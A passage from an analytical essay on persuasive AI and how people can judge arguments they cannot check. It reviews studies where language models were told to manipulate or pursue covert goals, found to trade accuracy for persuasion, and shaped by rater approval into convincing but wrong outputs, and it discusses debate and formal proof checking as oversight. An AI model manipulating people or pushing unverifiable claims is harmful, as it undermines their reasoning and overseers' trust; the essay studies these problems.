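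The Google DeepMind researchers also ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, they told a language model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They counted the manipulative cues in its messages and measured changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how successful the model was.

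This may be partly because ordinary persuasion was also at work, as the researchers recognise. It also shows how hard it would be to detect an arguer who selects sound arguments purely for their effect. His messages might contain no manipulative cues, and a measure of changed beliefs would give the same result for him as for an honest persuader.

### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person to agree with a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these people with others who had no such conversation.

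The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they just told it to be as persuasive as it could. Reframing the issue in terms of people's moral values worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive.

One part of the study tested a persuader similar to the adviser who foresees the effect of each argument. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points on average for models that their developers had already trained extensively.

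Tailoring messages to the listener also made little difference, adding about 0.4 points on average, even when the model had information about people's politics and their reasons for their views. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though other researchers have found a larger benefit. None of these studies shows foresight close to that of the imagined adviser.

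About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which between six and seven (30 per cent) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average condition.

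Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccuracy was a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When they told one model to make things up, it didn't become significantly more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert humans

A later set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

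The table shows how far each group shifted opinions, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

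The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but did not make them significantly more persuasive. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could say. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When it was limited to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. None of this suggests that the AI reasoned better than the debaters or better predicted what would move people.

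Speed can still make claims uncheckable. In a 14-minute conversation, the median length in these experiments, 37 claims come to about one every 23 seconds. Most people could look up a figure for hospital waiting times in a few minutes, but hardly anybody could look up 37 figures in the course of a debate that short while also taking part in it.

### Whether the AI bypassed anyone's reason

Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between three explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may give people another reason to change their minds, in which case the AI engages their reason much as a well-informed friend would. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them, as Mara may have done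 with her 200 steps.

More worryingly, people could hardly tell when the claims were false. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This looks rather like what the counterpart argument predicts for Mara, who would have been just as convinced by a wrong salinity figure.

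But these are correlations. The researchers did not randomly assign people to read versions of a message that differed in one fact. Accepting a false claim could also have been reasonable if people had good grounds to trust its source, though they probably didn't, since they were talking to an anonymous stranger.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted people again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect did not fade faster than the human one. This is slight evidence against the idea that the AI had simply overwhelmed people, because opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster. But both remaining effects are too small to show much about how people had been thinking.

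### Whether the worry is overblown

McKenna (2025) argues in *Sophistry on steroids* that some worries about persuasive AI are exaggerated. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has warned of "hyper-persuasion" by AI that is much more persuasive than any human. McKenna replies that persuasion is inherently difficult because people are *epistemically vigilant*, meaning they watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This is why advertising and propaganda typically have small effects, and better technology may not change that.

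McKenna wrote this when research suggested that AI was roughly as persuasive as humans. AI has since been more persuasive than expert humans, at least in typed conversations. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But most of the effect disappeared within months, and people outside an experiment may be less willing to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot.

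Vigilance is less reassuring when the listener can't check the argument, because it is mainly directed at the speaker. A warning about the speaker lowers trust in everything he says, including the parts that are right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28 per cent, so vigilance left the warned participants with more of their false belief.

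McKenna worries mainly about who produces the arguments. AI can generate them in enormous quantities, but building the systems is expensive, so a few powerful actors may come to dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". That could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than a human and every argument it gave were sound. People might assess each argument well and still hear mostly the ones that suited those actors.

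### Training on approval

An AI could also become convincing without being right even if nobody intends it. Developers often train chatbots by having people rate or compare replies, then making the kinds of reply those people prefer more likely. If the raters can't assess an argument, they can reward it only for seeming good.

Suppose Mara rates an AI's arguments about land, half of which are sound. As before, she approves of 95 per cent of the sound ones and 90 per cent of the flawed ones, while the agronomist approves of 95 per cent and 5 per cent. The developers can improve the AI in one of two ways. They can make it more careful, so that 90 per cent of its arguments are sound, or they can make it write more smoothly, which raises each rater's approval of every kind of argument by three percentage points. The overall approval rates would be:

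| Rater | Original AI | More careful AI | Smoother AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 92.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| The agronomist | 50% | 86% | 53% |

Training guided by Mara's approval will favour the smoother AI, which is wrong half the time. Training guided by the agronomist's approval would strongly favour the careful one. Mara isn't lazy or dishonest, and she slightly prefers sound arguments, but that preference is so weak that a small improvement in style sways her more than removing most of the mistakes.

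The model that picked the most persuasive replies offers a partial parallel. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted persuasion, and they trained the model to predict changes in belief rather than approval. They did not train it to prefer false claims, but it lowered the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

If Mara later takes advice from the smoother AI, it is unclear whether anyone is manipulating her. The AI may have no intentions, and its developers may sincerely want it to be accurate. McKenna suggests treating AI as a technology of persuasion, so that the people who deploy it are the persuaders. On that view, developers who rely on ratings while knowing that their raters can't tell good arguments from bad ones are much like the adviser who passed on a document he hadn't read. Developers who don't know this about their raters are harder to blame, but their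 AI is no safer for Mara.

The obvious remedy is to use raters like the agronomist, or to train the AI on questions whose answers somebody can verify independently. This works as long as such people and questions exist. But if the AI becomes far more capable than any expert, every rater will be in Mara's position on the hardest questions.

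## Checking by parts, by opponents or by proxy, and refusing to be moved

Someone who can't assess an argument may still be able to make sure she acts on it only if it is sound. Mara could have a computer check the steps, ask somebody to argue against selling, or rely on the adviser's record. She could also refuse to act on any argument she can't assess. The test for each is whether a flaw in the document would have led her to keep the land. If so, her decision depends on the quality of the argument, and the argument engages her reason indirectly, through a program or another person.

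### What a proof checker verifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which many mathematicians use, tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Someone who understands the statement being proved can therefore believe it because Lean accepted the proof, without following the proof herself. If a step had been wrong, she would not have had this reason to believe the statement.

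If somebody translated the adviser's inferences into Lean, it could check all of them. But it would treat his premises as assumptions, so it would accept the document even if the salinity figure were wrong. The translation would still help Mara by listing every assumption, which would have to include that no other consideration outweighs the ones given. Seeing this written down might prompt her to ask about planning applications.

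A translation can also hide a mistake. Suppose the document wrongly infers that the lower field is sodic because it is saline, and the translator, like Mara, thinks both words just mean salty. If he uses one formal term for both, Lean will accept the step, because it has become "the field is salty, so it is salty." The mistake is now in the premise that salty soil drains badly, which Lean doesn't check.

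*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives mathematical examples of the same problem. If a translator formalising the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers writes "prime" instead of "odd", Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. A subtler example involves the smallest number with a certain property. If no number has the property, a standard operation in Lean returns 0, so a proof about this nonexistent number can go through as a proof about zero.

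Even when the statement is right, the proof that Lean accepts may not be the one the author wrote. Bastounis and colleagues took the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrote a bad proof that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since it gives −1 when *x* is 0 and the original gives 1. When they asked a chatbot to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

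The chatbot had to change the proof for Lean to accept it, because a faithful translation of a bad proof cannot pass. An AI that keeps revising until Lean accepts its work will tend to repair the argument or find another one. The result can help establish whether the claim is true, but not whether the original proof is correct.

### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Every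 result in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had one.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean check.

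Many experts were in much the same position as Mara. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

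A Lean proof helps such a reader, but he still has to know what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and so proves less. In another, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

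Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

A mathematician who believes the theorem because of the Lean check is responding to a sound argument, but it may not be the one she read. This hardly matters if she only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But if she builds on an intermediate result from the paper, she may be relying on something nobody has checked. Similarly, a certificate might show that Mara ought to sell even though the reasons she copies from the document into her letter to the beneficiaries are wrong.

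Somebody also has to check that the translation is faithful, and another AI may not help much. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. A Lean user who went through the formalised statements could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly by using other AIs.

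### An opponent who points to the flaw

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole case, because each AI has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large piece of computer code. One AI writes the code, and the other claims that a function in it gives the wrong result. The first AI traces through the function line by line. Its opponent picks out one line that relies on a library of existing code and says the library doesn't work as claimed. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation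 is for a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

Suppose Mara hires a second agronomist to argue against selling. The adviser divides his argument into two halves and defends both. The agronomist chooses the half with the mistake, the adviser divides that half in two, and so on. After at most eight rounds, they have narrowed 200 steps down to one. Mara might not be able to judge that step unaided, but the agronomist can show her a textbook page on why saline soil needn't be sodic.

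Mara can detect a mistake this way only if her opponent can find it and wants to, and she recognises it when he shows it to her. If the agronomist can't find a mistake, she has some evidence that there isn't one. She has judged a small part of the argument herself and inferred from his failure to refute it that the rest is sound.

As a rough illustration, suppose the agronomist finds 80 per cent of serious flaws and Mara recognises 90 per cent of those he shows her. She would then miss about 28 per cent of the flaws. Suppose also that bad objections lead her to reject one in ten of the sound arguments she would otherwise have accepted. Unaided, she accepted 95 per cent of sound arguments and 90 per cent of flawed ones. With the agronomist's help, she accepts about 86 per cent of sound ones and 25 per cent of flawed ones. If half the arguments are sound, the probability that one she accepts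 is sound rises from 51 to 77 per cent.

An opponent can also mention things the adviser left out. Mara can't learn about the railway station from Lean, but a well-informed opponent would mention it at once.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes both sides in a debate know that an argument is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Beth Barnes with identifying it in 2020, after it came up naturally in experiments on debate.

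Suppose somebody claims that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is prime. He divides the possible factors into 200 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Some tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor, so his opponent may be certain that at least one of the 200 claims is false. But to win the debate, she has to say which one, and that requires finding a factor. A computer can do that easily for a number this size, but nobody knows how to do it in a reasonable time for a large enough number. If she guesses, she will probably choose a range with no factor, and the judge will see him defend his claim successfully.

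The same thing could happen to Mara. The agronomist might know from similar farms nearby that the adviser's forecast of future rents is far too low, but be unable to find the faulty step. Mara might then take his failure to point out a mistake as evidence that the argument is sound. An adviser could exploit this by writing an argument whose mistakes are hard even for an expert to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy called *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that part. In each round, the prover scores points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points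 if it is wrong. In the final round, a human decides who is right.

A simplified case with a single round shows why hiding a flaw doesn't pay. Suppose exactly one of 200 steps is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator says that the argument as a whole fails and that each step has a 99.5 per cent chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.005 points if the step is true and loses 0.995 if it is false. On average she gains:

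(199/200 × 0.005) − (1/200 × 0.995) = 0

She can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate either.

But an estimator could say the same about a sound argument. The prover could then show only that the estimator was off by half a percentage point on one step, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the probability of the whole only slightly. If 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, ten of them would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so that argument is fairly stable. The adviser's chain of 200 steps is unstable because a single mistake breaks it.

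The prover also has to be able to answer every part correctly and find a stable way to divide up the argument. If she can't do both, she may lose even when her argument is sound. The method protects against false arguments either way, but it may reject the kind of long deductive argument that Mara received.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the human's answers in the final round as correct. They designed the method to train AI systems to be honest, not to judge a single document. An earlier version of their main theorem had a mistake because of how they had defined stability, which three of them later found and fixed.

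### Experiments with debate

Some early results were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could quote from it. After reading a debate, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent. With neither the story nor a debate, the figures were 60 and 48 per cent.

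These judges mainly lacked information that a quotation could supply. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to subjects such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could often see the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. Debate helped less there and did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. Mara needs both kinds of help, since she has never heard of the railway station and can't follow the soil chemistry.

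Both teams also tested *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone who asks a chatbot a question is usually in this position. Judges did worse with consultancy than with debate when the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time. This assignment may exaggerate the benefit of debate for Mara, because a real adviser usually chooses which side to argue for.

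Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. People chose between a true and a false statement, read short arguments by an AI, and chose again:

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
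| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but people could get 50 per cent by guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged debates individually and 80 heard a single adviser. If so, the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

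Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. In more varied groups, judges in an incorrect minority were the more likely to switch.

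In a second experiment on debate, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker AI judged whether a stronger one had solved a programming or logic problem. In some cases, another copy of the stronger AI acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

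In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after the critic responded, treating its disagreement as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues recognise, and computers can check the answers to all of these problems. But Mara could make the same mistake if she believed the agronomist only because he sounds confident, since she would just be deferring to a different person.

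Further exchanges between the two sides added almost nothing to the critic's first response. If the same is true of people, Mara may not need a long debate, because one independent critic who tells her exactly where to look could give her most of the benefit.

### Deferring on purpose

Mara could also decide that she can't check the argument and stop trying. She might take the adviser's word for it because he has advised the trust well for years and earns the same fee whether or not she sells. Hardwig and Goldman have already given reasons why such trust can be rational. Under a policy of *informed deference*, Mara also knows she is deferring and has looked for reasons not to.

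The argument itself does not persuade Mara here, but the adviser can still respect her reason by telling her honestly what she needs to know to decide whether to trust him. Her decision still depends indirectly on whether the argument is sound, but only if he is likely to notice and withdraw a flawed argument and she is likely to notice if he stops being reliable.

The second of these is harder than it sounds. An adviser who gets one recommendation in seven wrong would still get 20 out of 20 right almost 5 per cent of the time. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, Mara would need about 300 recommendations without a mistake. She also usually sees only how things turned out, and a bad argument can lead to a good result.

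A good record can mislead her in other ways. The adviser may have earned it on questions about rent, which tells her little about his claims on soil chemistry. Or he may have been honest about small matters to prepare for one large lie, like the man in *Trust Me*. The record may also leave out his failures. Sutherland thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve as well as those it solved. Someone deciding how far to trust the manuscripts without a Lean check would also want to know how often the model's proofs are wrong.

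An adviser's incentives are often easier to see than his reliability, but harder to set correctly than one might expect. Suppose the adviser earns £30,000 if Mara sells and must pay her £100,000 if anyone later finds a serious flaw in his argument. If a serious flaw has a 50 per cent chance of being found, a selfish adviser will send any argument he thinks is less than 60 per cent likely to contain one. The penalty would have to be £600,000 to stop him from sending arguments with even a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. It would be simpler to pay him the same fee whatever she decides.

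People can defer even when they haven't seen the argument. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, rests on a firm mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. For now, a layperson has little more than the word of a company that benefits from the claim. If the committee checks and endorses the proof, she will have some reason to believe the result.

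Above all, informed deference is no use to a listener who, like Mara at first, thinks she has assessed the argument herself.

### Refusing to act on arguments one can't refute

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends a more stubborn policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, and finding him obviously right. He then found a rebuttal obviously right, and then the reply to that rebuttal. This stopped only when he read other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another.

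Alexander concludes that if false arguments about ancient history convince him as easily as true ones, then his finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. He should therefore keep his earlier opinion, even if he can't say what is wrong with the argument. He is applying the reasoning behind the counterpart argument to himself, and his conclusion is nearly right for Mara.

The policy protects you from someone who can outargue you on any subject, because his skill at arguing no longer gives him power over you. It could have saved Jacques from his cousin's arguments against God's existence. He could have admitted that he had no answer to them and still refused to act on them. He would only have needed to think that he was in no position to bet his life on them, not that they were wrong.

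Refusing to be moved also means rejecting sound arguments. A trustee who refuses every argument she can't refute will never be cheated by a clever adviser, but she also can't benefit from a clever adviser's good advice. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but also that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

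The cost of refusing to act depends on who is giving the advice. Suppose selling gains the trust £100,000 if the argument is sound and loses it £100,000 if it isn't. We estimated earlier that an argument Mara accepts has about a 51 per cent chance of being sound if it comes from the indifferent adviser and about 91 per cent if it comes from the sincere one. On average, refusing to act therefore costs the trust about £3,000 with the indifferent adviser and £83,000 with the sincere one. A bad sale could plausibly lose twice as much as a good one gains, because Mara can't undo it. In that case, refusing saves the trust about £46,000 on average with the indifferent adviser but still costs it about £74,000 with the sincere one.

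Refusal also isn't neutral, because a decision by Mara to keep the land would affect the beneficiaries just as selling it would. A tenant who pays too little rent would benefit if she ignored arguments about farming. Refusing doesn't always free her from relying on others either, because she has to get her existing opinion from somewhere. Alexander himself falls back on what the experts believe.

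This is the only one of the four policies under which Mara's decision doesn't depend at all on how good the argument is, because she keeps the land either way. The argument neither engages her reason nor bypasses it. The policy can still be reasonable, since she adopts it after judging her own abilities correctly.

### The four policies in Mara's case

Each policy protects Mara from some flaws better than others:

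| | Document treats saline soil as sodic | Salinity figure is wrong | Document omits the railway station | Main cost if the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine check | Catches it if the translation keeps the terms apart | Misses it | Misses it, but lists the assumption that nothing else matters more | Translating the document |
| Debate | Catches it if the opponent can show her the mistake | Catches it if the opponent has the soil tested again | Catches it if the opponent knows about the station | A bad objection may persuade her |
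| Informed deference | Relies on the adviser to catch it | Relies on the adviser to check it | Relies on the adviser to know and mention it | Little, if he deserves her trust |
| Refusal | She keeps the land | She keeps the land | She keeps the land | She loses a good sale |

A machine check gives her the firmest protection, but only against bad inferences, and most of what could go wrong with the sale is in the premises. Debate can catch the widest range of errors and relies most on her own judgement, because the opponent shows her a particular page and she has to look at it. It is also the easiest check for the adviser to undermine, for instance by recommending a friend as the opponent.

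She could also combine these approaches by refusing to sell for a month, paying an agronomist a fixed fee to find the weakest step, and asking a land agent what the document leaves out. If neither finds a problem she can confirm, she could take the adviser's word for the rest. She still wouldn't understand the discounting, but she would have a fair chance of catching a serious mistake before selling.

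A sincere adviser has good reason to welcome this, since he wants her to sell only if the argument is sound. If he instead tells her that the buyer needs an answer by this evening, that may be true. But if he made up the deadline so that she wouldn't call the agronomist, he has deceived her and stopped her decision from depending on the quality of his argument, even if all 200 steps are correct.
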